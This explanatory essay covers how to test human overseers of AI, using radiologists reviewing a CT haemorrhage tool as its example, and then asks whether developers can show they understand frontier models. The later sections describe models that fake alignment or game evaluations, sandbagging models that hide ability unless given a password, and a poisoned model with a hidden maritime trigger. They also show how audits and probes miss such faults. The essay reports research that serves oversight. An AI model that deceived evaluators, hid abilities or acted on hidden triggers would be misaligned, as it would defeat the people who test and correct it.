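| Evaluation, on the task domain | Reading scans with the tool switched off | Checking that the person is a qualified doctor |
| Application, on the system's behaviour | Predicting the tool's outputs, then working through a session with planted errors | Listing the tool's known weaknesses |
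| Comprehension, on the evidence | Explaining what a detection rate means, with unfamiliar numbers | Quoting the manufacturer's detection rate |

The clinician should have to pass each part separately. If the hospital added the scores together, a radiologist who understood the statistics very well could pass despite missing bleeds.

Other roles need different material. The safety officer could receive several months of invented records, including a software update that makes the tool miss more bleeds, and have to decide when to raise the alarm. The independent validator could receive a study with a hidden flaw. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and found that making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. An examiner could delete a validation report's statement that the study left out blurred scans.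 The validator would then have to notice that the hospital collected 1,200 scans but the results cover only 1,000.

Examiners can also use a check from the NRC and drop a question if someone could do the job safely without knowing the answer. For example, they would not ask radiologists how many layers the tool's network has.

### Setting the pass mark by expert judgement

Many examiners choose a round number such as 70% or 80%, but the same number can be lenient on an easy test and harsh on a difficult one. The best-known way to take difficulty into account is the *Angoff method*, which the American testing expert William Angoff described in 1971. It has three steps:

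1. A panel of experts agrees on what a borderline candidate can do. This is someone only just good enough for the role.
2. For each question, each expert estimates what percentage of borderline candidates would answer correctly.
3. The average of all these estimates becomes the pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three experts and five questions about the CT tool.

| What the candidate must do | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
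|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the conditions in which the tool performs worse | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Explain why most flags can be false | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Predict that the tool will flag a calcium deposit | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Find a bleed that the tool missed | 90% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Explain why another hospital's results may not apply | 50% | 60% | 55% | 55% |

The pass mark is 74%. On their own, the experts would have set it at 76%, 69% and 77%. They disagree most about the missed bleed, perhaps because expert B noticed that it is faint. In practice, panels often discuss such differences, look at how real candidates did, and then estimate again.

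The NRC asks for similar estimates, but it keeps the pass mark at 80% and uses them to adjust the questions, so that 70–90% of candidates should be able to answer each one. Reviewers estimate the difficulty of each question, and their average is usually more reliable than the question writer's estimate, because people tend to underestimate how hard their own speciality is. The NRC also warns against reaching the right average by mixing very easy questions with very hard ones, because a question that everybody answers correctly doesn't help separate safe candidates from unsafe ones.

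The Angoff method requires experts to imagine a borderline candidate, which is difficult. When Impara and Plake tested this in 1998, teachers were not very accurate at estimating how borderline pupils in their own classes would do on a science test.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that the method predicts how a barely acceptable person would score, and that score may not be good enough for patients. If the panel thinks borderline radiologists would find 80% of the bleeds the tool misses, the method sets the pass mark at 80%. The hospital should instead base the pass mark on how many bleeds would go undetected. The tool in the earlier example misses 4 bleeds in 1,000 scans, or 48 a year in a hospital that does 12,000. Radiologists who catch 80% of these would leave about ten undetected each year, and those who catch 90% would leave about five. Doctors and managers have to decide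 which figure they can accept.

It is reasonable to use the Angoff method for the written questions and a standard based on harm for catching errors. The NRC similarly allows candidates to get a fifth of the written questions wrong but fails them for a second critical mistake in the simulator.

### Checklists and empirical tests

A regulator or auditor may want to know whether a hospital's oversight works without examining every radiologist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. An auditor could use a checklist based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, with items such as these:

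- Someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much.
- The overseer has had adequate training on what the system can and can't do.
- There is a stop button.

Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override the system correctly. They could also compare different screens, explanations or working conditions to see which ones help.

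Checklists take little effort, but a hospital could tick all three items on the day it installs the tool, even if its radiologists then accepted every output. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, judges oversight by whether it improves outcomes, and an attendance list from a training course is not evidence that it does.

Empirical tests provide better evidence but require time, money and people who know how to run experiments. Their results may not hold at another hospital or after a change of staff. Hospitals can't rely much on published experiments either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success.

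Some requirements are hard to test by any method. If a hiring system rejects an applicant and experts disagree about whether that was unfair, an examiner can't say whether an overseer was wrong to accept the rejection. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify whatever they had done.

They suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result about the wrong thing, so it may be better to divide the work by subject. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the stop button exists, that the radiologist has the authority to overrule the tool and that the rota allows enough time. The auditor needs a test to find out whether the radiologist can recognise a false flag, because that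 depends on ability.

### Measuring how well people catch errors

The percentage of correct decisions can be a misleading score for an overseer. If an AI tool is right on 95% of scans, a radiologist who approves every output without looking will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of the tool's errors.

*Signal detection theory* provides better measures than accuracy. It applies whenever people make a yes-or-no judgement from imperfect evidence, such as whether a witness is lying or a scan shows a tumour. Accuracy mixes up how well people can tell the two situations apart with how readily they say "yes", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers. Here the "signal" is an error by the AI system, and saying "yes" means objecting to its output.

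Suppose a radiologist reviews 40 scans together with the haemorrhage tool's outputs. The examiner has made sure that 20 of the outputs are wrong, but the radiologist doesn't know how many are.

| | Tool wrong (20 scans) | Tool right (20 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist objects | 16 hits | 3 false alarms |
| Radiologist accepts | 4 misses | 17 correct acceptances |

The hit rate is 16/20, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 3/20, or 15%. The usual measure of how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

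d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.04 for 15%. The radiologist's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.04, or about 1.9. Someone who objects at random has a d′ of 0, because they object to right and wrong outputs at the same rate. The formula gives no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, so examiners usually add half a case to each of the four counts before calculating the rates.

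People with the same d′ are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but they can differ in how readily they object. On the same assumptions, a more trusting radiologist with a d′ of 1.9 might raise false alarms on 5% of correct outputs and catch 59% of errors. A more suspicious one might catch 91% of errors but object to 30% of correct outputs. The trusting radiologist may only need to be told that a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second look, rather than given more training in reading scans.

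The hospital should therefore set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate, and use d′ to work out why someone failed. A high d′ with too few hits suggests that the person objects too rarely. A low d′ suggests that they can't tell when the tool is wrong.

These rates also show how misleading accuracy can be. In 1,000 scans from a tool that is right 95% of the time, the radiologist in the table would catch 40 of the 50 errors and object to about 142 correct outputs. The radiologist's accuracy would be about 85%, compared with 95% for the colleague who approves everything and catches none of the errors.

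*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the design of the screen both significantly affected how well they found errors. Radiologists should therefore take the test on the screens they use at work.

### How many planted errors are enough

Luck has a large influence on a score based on only 20 errors. This radiologist caught 16, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate of about 58% to 92%. The radiologist may therefore miss as many as two errors in five or as few as one in twelve. The false alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%, and d′ from about 1.0 to 2.8.

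The hospital should look at each kind of error separately, but doing so increases the uncertainty. Suppose the 20 errors were 10 false flags and 10 missed bleeds, and the radiologist caught all the false flags but only 6 of the missed bleeds. The overall result would still be 80%, although the radiologist did much worse on the more dangerous errors. With only 10 cases, the interval for missed bleeds runs from about 31% to 83%.

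To be 95% confident that the radiologist catches at least 90% of errors, the hospital needs to plant 29 errors, and the radiologist has to catch them all. A person who catches exactly 90% has a 5.2% chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29. If the hospital allows some misses, it needs to plant more errors.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true hit rate of 90% | 95% | 99% |
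|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 154 | 9 | 5% | 76% | Nearly 100% |

The shortest test would fail about three quarters of the radiologists who catch 95% of errors, even though they exceed the standard. To pass three quarters of them, the hospital would need 154 planted errors, plus a similar number of correct outputs to measure false alarms. This would take days of each radiologist's time.

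Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose the same strict standard for companies that want to use AI agents with human review. The lower end of the confidence interval has to be above the target, not just the measured result. The system's reliability also depends partly on its human reviewers, so a company has to measure their success rate or state openly that it is an assumption. Suppose an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, while people handle the rest. If people get 90% of their cases right, overall accuracy is 83%, but if they get only 60% right, it falls to 74%. People may do worse than expected because the agent passes them the hardest cases.

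The strict standard may be impractical for individual overseers, so the hospital has to decide when to give them the benefit of the doubt. The radiologist who caught 16 of 20 errors has not shown a 90% hit rate, but could keep working under the retraining rule suggested earlier, which applies after five misses in 20. The hospital should require proof of ability from a candidate who wants to approve scans that nobody else will check, but it should need evidence of a problem before removing an experienced radiologist from the rota.

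The hospital can also combine results to judge its training. If ten radiologists each reviewed 20 different errors and together caught 160 of the 200, the interval for the group would be roughly 74% to 85%. This would show that the department falls short of 90%, but not which radiologists do.

### Choosing errors to plant

Planted errors should resemble the ones that overseers need to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that was easy to overlook. People were often very confident while missing the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. These people would have passed a test made up only of obvious failures, even though they missed the subtle ones.

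The safest source of realistic errors is the tool's own past mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often a checker misses a system's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. If radiologists miss 20% of invented errors but 40% of the tool's real ones, the ratio is 2, and a test built from invented errors would understate their real miss rate by half. This could happen if the tool makes errors on the same scans that radiologists find difficult.

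Someone other than the examiner should confirm that each error is real and matters. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws planted in experiment designs, human reviewers see the original and the altered design side by side and say which is sounder. Only then do they learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair. Two radiologists could check planted CT errors in the same way.

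Overseers should also have to give a reason for each objection, since they may reject a wrong output by luck. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) did this for automated checks on scientific code. The checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. One reviewer in the pipeline, the "co-lead", rejected 46 of them and gave the right defect as its reason in 44 cases.

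The same project ran 69 changes without planted defects through the checks. Most objections to these changes identified real weaknesses. An examiner who automatically counted every objection as a false alarm would have penalised good work. When a radiologist objects to a supposedly correct output, an expert should look at the scan again before marking the objection wrong.

### How examinations go wrong

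Questions leak because radiologists talk to each other and unusual scans are easy to remember. The NRC limits questions from existing collections to 75% of an examination. Exam writers can also alter an old question, for example by changing the conditions so that a formerly wrong option becomes right. For the CT test, an examiner could show a familiar scan with a different output. If the tool wrongly flagged a calcium deposit last year, this year's output could correctly leave it unflagged, and a radiologist who remembered only to object to that scan would answer incorrectly.

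Coaching can raise scores without improving oversight. A trainer who knows that half of the outputs in the test are wrong might tell candidates to object whenever they are in doubt. The NRC doesn't let people with detailed knowledge of an examination coach its candidates, and nobody may hint at what will or won't come up. It also warns examiners not to reveal through their tone of voice or body language that a candidate has made a mistake. Hospitals can also raise the pass rate without improving oversight, by adjusting the training or the pass mark until enough people pass. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by requiring a new set of cases whenever a company changes its review policy after seeing the results.

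Tests also contain far more errors than ordinary work, which saves time, but people who expect errors look harder for them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A radiologist who catches 90% of errors in a test where half the outputs are wrong may therefore catch a much smaller share on a normal shift.

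A realistic error rate would make the test much longer. If 5% of outputs were wrong, the radiologist would have to review 580 scans to see 29 errors, which is almost three months' work for someone who reads 200 a month. One compromise is to use a short test with many errors to decide who may start, then plant occasional errors over the following months in practice lists that look like ordinary work. A radiologist who can catch errors when looking for them in the first test may later stop looking, and the planted errors would show this.

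Finally, a test can remain in use after the version of the AI system it was written for has been replaced. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, had a similar problem when it repeated an experiment after about five months. It had called the model by a general name, which the supplier could redirect to a newer version. The study therefore couldn't separate the effects of the settings it was comparing from changes over time.

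A hospital should record the tool's version next to every test result and check the answer key after each update. Otherwise, a radiologist who correctly predicts that the new version won't flag a calcium deposit may lose a mark because the answer key is still based on the old version, which flagged it.

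## Testing whether developers and auditors understand a frontier model

An examiner can mark a radiologist's answers because other experts can establish what each scan shows. Nobody has a similar answer key for whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) is *aligned*. An aligned model pursues the aims its developers intended, even when nobody is checking. A model could pass every test and still pursue other aims afterwards.

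In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) proposed testing the developers as well as the model. In an *understanding-based evaluation*, developers must show they know what sort of model they have made and why their training produced it.

### Why good behaviour may not settle the question

Hubinger is more concerned with alignment than capability. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, while an *alignment evaluation* tests whether it would try. Hubinger sets out the assumptions behind each kind of test in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, a second essay from 2023.

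| Test | What it can assess | What evaluators have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model questions or tasks | Capability and alignment | The model is not gaming the test |
| First train it on the task by trial and error | Mainly capability | The model does not avoid the successful actions that training would reward |
| First train it on worked examples of the task | Capability | The model cannot manipulate how training changes it |
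| Test the developers' understanding | Alignment | Unknown |

Training makes it harder for a model to hide a skill, because a model that deliberately underperforms does badly on the task and training pushes it to do better. A model that only pretends to be aligned already gives the answers that training rewards, so training does not push it to change. The first test in the table is therefore the main behavioural test of alignment, and also the easiest to game.

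Making the test more realistic may not be enough. Hubinger borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the two factors of RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but evaluators can't find them, so they can't create the situation that would make it misbehave.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the general point into a theorem. Let θ and θ′ be two possible sets of aims, and let P(D | θ) be the probability that a model with aims θ produces the test results D. If both sets of aims lead to the same behaviour in every situation that the test covers, then

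P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible D

and no way of scoring the results can reveal which aims the model has. One of the paper's examples is an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails surround the bridge, but in ordinary use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, another gets lost without guardrails, and a third takes a dangerous short cut when guardrails are scarce. All three would pass the test.

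The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Any finite test has this limit, including a test of the haemorrhage tool on 1,000 scans. The theorem shows that good behaviour can't prove alignment, but it doesn't give the probability that a model that passes is misaligned. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find faults and measure how a model behaves under the conditions they cover.

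A second result in the paper is more useful to someone designing a test. Let I be the amount of information that the model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and V the largest difference in the probability of any action, or group of actions, between tests and ordinary use. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If guardrails are the only clue and the two settings are equally likely, I is about 0.22 nats, so V is at most 0.66. If tests looked exactly like ordinary use, I and V would both be 0. Realistic tests therefore leave a model less room to behave differently in the two settings, but they might still never include a rare trigger.

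Researchers have produced this kind of hidden fault unintentionally as well as on purpose. Owain Evans, who directs the research organisation Truthful AI, described one case to Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on normal recipes, except that those with fish or seafood included a harmful ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Standard safety tests would probably miss this because few testers would think to mention the sea, though somebody who knew the training data might.

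### What a standard of understanding would have to satisfy

Hubinger wants a standard that developers could meet by any method that gives them good reason to believe the model is safe, including studying the network's internal mechanism. Such a standard leaves room for better methods, and developers may accept it more readily.

The standard also has to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger later added that it should concern the worst case, because someone who understands how a model behaves on typical inputs may know nothing about the rare input that causes a disaster. This is the hardest requirement to meet. He knew of no clear case in which anyone understood a model that well, so there was no example to base a pass mark on.

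Finally, the requirement should become stricter as models become more capable. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, capability tests are enough to show that it is safe in this respect. Once a model could cause one, its developers need evidence that it won't try. A fixed standard would either burden developers of weak models for little benefit or be too lax for strong ones.

Hubinger would keep behavioural tests, which could find the first deceptive model and give researchers something to study, but he worries that regulators will make them the whole standard. If regulators treated any model that passed as safe, developers would have less reason to do the harder work of finding out whether it was deceptive.

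### Predicting what training will do

Developers can demonstrate that they understand a model by predicting how it will behave in situations its training did not cover. Experts did badly at this in a well-known case. Betley and colleagues (2025) gave language models a small amount of extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

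Some people said afterwards that they would have expected this. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans, one of the researchers, as replying that the team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and that those surveyed had not expected them. The survey answers are better evidence than anyone's recollection because the respondents gave them without knowing the outcome. But this is only one surprise, and researchers may have published it partly because it was surprising.

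Forecasts have since improved, at least for familiar kinds of failure. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as flattering users or deceiving them. They tested forecasters on datasets and models not used to develop the method. When they showed leading AI models the data and asked for a forecast, the best one ranked a harmful case above a harmless one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

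The paper's own forecaster scored 80%. An AI agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes the model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often training has caused that misbehaviour before and how often the model already shows it. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, only about 22% of cases were harmful. If its error rate is the same for harmful and harmless cases, then in 1,000 cases with that mix it would catch about 153 of the 220 harmful ones and raise about 236 false alarms.

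Hubinger had anticipated that such forecasts might not prove understanding, because developers could make good predictions by training a similar model and watching what it does, without learning why. Chen, Lee and colleagues tried something close to this by showing forecasters how weaker models had turned out after the same training. This worked less well than their formula, but the formula doesn't explain much either, because it relies almost entirely on how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour of any kind. The formula also learned from multiple-choice answers. When they used its ratings to remove bad training data, models improved on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

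A more basic objection is that people who predict a model's ordinary behavior well may still fail to predict its dangerous behavior. Suppose a deceptive model imitates ordinary writing until it has a good opportunity to do harm. Until then, anyone good at predicting ordinary writing could predict the model's output well, even word by word, without knowing much about its internal workings.

### Whether anyone can explain emergent misalignment

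Hubinger suggested that it might be enough, at first, for developers to explain failures after they occur. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether they can do this. Evans's leading explanation is that a language model plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that training on sabotaged code changes the character. A generally malicious assistant may be a simpler fit to the data than one that is kind and honest except when writing Python. Evans told Qureshi that this is not yet a full explanation.

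Some experiments on models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, support it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of activations that existed before the harmful training. Removing the pattern throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the pattern matters, because changing it changed the behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers to different questions would be afterwards.

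*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons for caution. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They found little evidence of stable internal signs of the change. These results may be compatible with the persona explanation, since one pattern could underlie the misbehaviour while superficial features of the data determine when it takes hold.

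Misbehaviour may not be a single thing to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and finds that models with almost the same overall rate can differ considerably in what they do wrong. An explanation of the overall rate could therefore miss the fault that matters most to a particular user.

### Causal scrubbing

Someone who claims to know how a network works should be able to say which changes inside it would make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses this idea to test explanations of a network's internal mechanism. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.) Its small example is a network that reads three numbers and answers whether the first or second is greater than 3. Suppose a researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C doesn't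 matter. The test works like this:

1. Run the network on the numbers (5, 6, 7). If the claim is right, A's activation means "greater than 3".
2. Run it on (8, 0, 4). A's activation should mean the same thing, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Return to the first input, but swap in A's activation from the second. Swap in C's activation from any input at all.
4. Make many such swaps on many inputs, and compare the network's accuracy with what it was before.

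If the claim is right, the accuracy should hardly change. But suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 4. The network answers "yes" to (8, 0, 4). After a swap with an input that begins with 4, it would answer "no", and the researcher would learn that the explanation was wrong.

Hubinger mainly objects that a useless explanation can pass the test. A researcher could claim that every part of the network matters for everything it does. That claim permits no swaps, so the accuracy can't fall. The test also averages over a chosen set of inputs. If only one input in 1,000 began with 4, the mistake about part A would barely affect the score, although a dangerous failure might depend on such a rare input. A standard based on causal scrubbing would also require one particular form of explanation, which conflicts with the aim of leaving the method open.

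Redwood's researchers have worked on the first problem. In reply to Hubinger, one described experiments that penalise larger explanations and let an adversary look for parts wrongly labelled unimportant. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* addresses a related question. It offers statistical tests of whether a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly performs a task, contains anything it doesn't need. In two of the published circuits it examined, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

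Another problem is that Redwood demonstrated causal scrubbing on tiny models, a network that checks whether brackets are balanced and a language model with two layers. Even a perfect score would have shown only that researchers understood one behaviour of such a model.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Their findings can then be checked against the known flaw. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that rewarded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four investigating teams found the hidden objective. The successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. With so few teams, other differences between them might also have affected the result.

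That game included no innocent models. Investigators who are sure that something is wrong may look harder, and such a game can't show how often they would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by adding decoys. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

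A blue team of the same size spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using *probes*, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two models correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

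Training on a single correct answer made both sandbaggers show their full ability. But it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter much for a capability test, since evaluators mainly need to know what the model can do, and they can remove any sandbagging without first detecting it. No similar remedy exists for alignment, because evaluators don't have a correct answer that would bring out a model's real aims.

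Human teams are expensive, and nobody can fairly repeat an audit after learning what the model was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess it. The investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

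| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a device that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| The same, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| The same, plus many text openings for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The best tool didn't look inside the model; it had an AI assistant write varied openings and let the model continue them outside the usual chat format. Tools that did look inside helped with some models, but on average made results slightly worse for those with the strongest training against confession. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for the most difficult type of model, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confession. Repeating the audit might not help, since it may fail again for the same reason.

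Having the right evidence was often not enough to identify a model's hidden behaviour. In one case, the model wrote code that merely reproduced the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features pointed to the input and output format of programming contests. The investigator saw this clue but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and usually missed the behaviour. A radiologist who mistakes a calcium deposit for blood makes the same kind of error. Honesty steering caused a different problem by making models confess to faults they didn't have.

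Other tests of tools that look inside a model have been more encouraging. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations scored 21% on a task in which a model keeps a word secret, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a panel of others to find features that only it has. In all six runs, the highest-ranked feature was the objective planted in the model, in one case promoting a fictional brand of mousse. However, the ranking compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, and a real auditor may not know which are which.

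Planted faults may also be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues, whose three interpretability tools did not improve predictions of natural behaviour, suggest that narrow training leaves behind ideas unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, which a tool can pick out. When a model misreads code because of its variable names, by contrast, the cause is visible in the code itself and the tool shows nothing odd. An auditing game therefore tests whether tools can find a certain kind of flaw. As Hubinger objected, it doesn't show that anyone understands the particular model a company wants to release.

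### What researchers can read inside a model

Two results from late 2026 suggest that networks are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought when they assumed that each neuron, the basic unit of a network, mixes several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

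If these findings hold for the largest models, they remove one obstacle to understanding the mechanism, but developers and auditors would still need to work out how the neurons act together. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, when a change to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

Developers already use internal evidence in *system cards*, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses it to investigate whether a model privately recognises that it is being tested, thinks about how it will be graded, or has negative emotions that it doesn't express. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards' statements about how far to trust the tools are mostly hedged.

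Many researchers see such tools as a source of ideas for later testing, but the tools may add little even for this more modest purpose. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a tool to suggest why a model behaved strangely. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, the AI model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

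Santos-Grueiro's argument also partly applies to internal evidence. A tool that reads activations shows what the network is computing at that moment. Evans told Qureshi that activation oracles might reveal that a malicious trigger had gone off, but was less optimistic that they could find an inactive one. An auditor who never mentions the sea might see nothing wrong in the seafood model's activations either. The fault must be in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, but finding it in them is much harder.

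### Whether interpretability will find deception

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that current approaches will not produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. His argument covers both behavioural tests and methods that examine a model's internal workings. He thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards. He also thinks that people who regard it as the only answer hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than they apply to interpretability.

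One commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that internal evidence would convince others that a model was deceptive, even if the researchers who found it were sure. Taylor's blue team had a similar problem when one probe correctly pointed to a sandbagging model but the team found it hard to know whether to trust the result. A second commenter sees a narrower use for interpretability in checking whether the reasoning a model writes down matches the reasoning that produced its answer.

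Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful. He argues that people can currently discover a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. If they could look inside the model, they might systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Amodei is describing the benefits of interpretability if it succeeds, and Nanda doubts whether it will succeed reliably enough. They could therefore agree that the research is valuable but disagree about how much safety should depend on it.

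Nanda's team has since given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's switch to methods that researchers can check on tasks with measurable results. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where adding a pattern to the activations worked better than more complicated methods. If adding such a pattern can make a model treat a test as ordinary use, it would weaken the clue on which Santos-Grueiro's argument depends. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple and often work. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

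The neuron findings came after these statements and might make Nanda more optimistic. But they concern how readable the parts of a network are, while his doubt is about reliability. A method that caught nine out of ten deceptive models would be a great scientific success, but it would still miss one in ten, so it would be a poor basis for trusting a model that passed.

### Which level auditors have reached

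On the four levels used for the haemorrhage tool, auditors and developers have reached different levels for different objects of understanding.

| Object of understanding | Level reached for frontier models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System's behaviour | Application, for some familiar faults | Forecasts are better than chance, and investigators find many planted faults |
| Evidence about the system | Evaluation | Researchers can identify what a test leaves open and design a better one |
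| Internal mechanism | Comprehension, for some parts | They can describe neurons and patterns, and sometimes change behaviour through them |

The first entry is generous because most of the results come from smaller models than companies now release, and AI systems did much of the forecasting and investigating. The results show what people can achieve with AI tools rather than what they understand themselves. The entry for evidence is the most reliable, because people can find the weakness in a test without knowing the model's real aims.

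None of the tests shows that auditors have reached the evaluation level on whether a frontier model is aligned. At that level, they could tell an aligned model from one that only behaves well, and would withhold approval from the second. Taylor's blue team couldn't reliably tell honest models from sandbaggers, even though the fault was simpler than a hidden aim and the team knew what kind of fault to look for. A regulator who required the evaluation level today would be asking for something no developer has demonstrated.

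A regulator could still require less and raise the standard as models become more capable. Before training, developers could record which faults they expect the data to cause, and an outsider could compare the record with the results. Auditors could qualify by examining a set of models, some with planted faults and some harmless decoys, with limits on both false accusations and missed faults. When a model fails in use, its developers could have to explain why. Hubinger proposed a demanding way to check such an explanation, which is to remove the training data that supposedly caused the failure, retrain the model without adding anything, and see whether the failure disappears. Retraining a frontier model this way would cost too much, so developers would have to try it on a smaller model or find an approximation, and then argue that the result carries over.

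## Auditing whether researchers understand work done by AI

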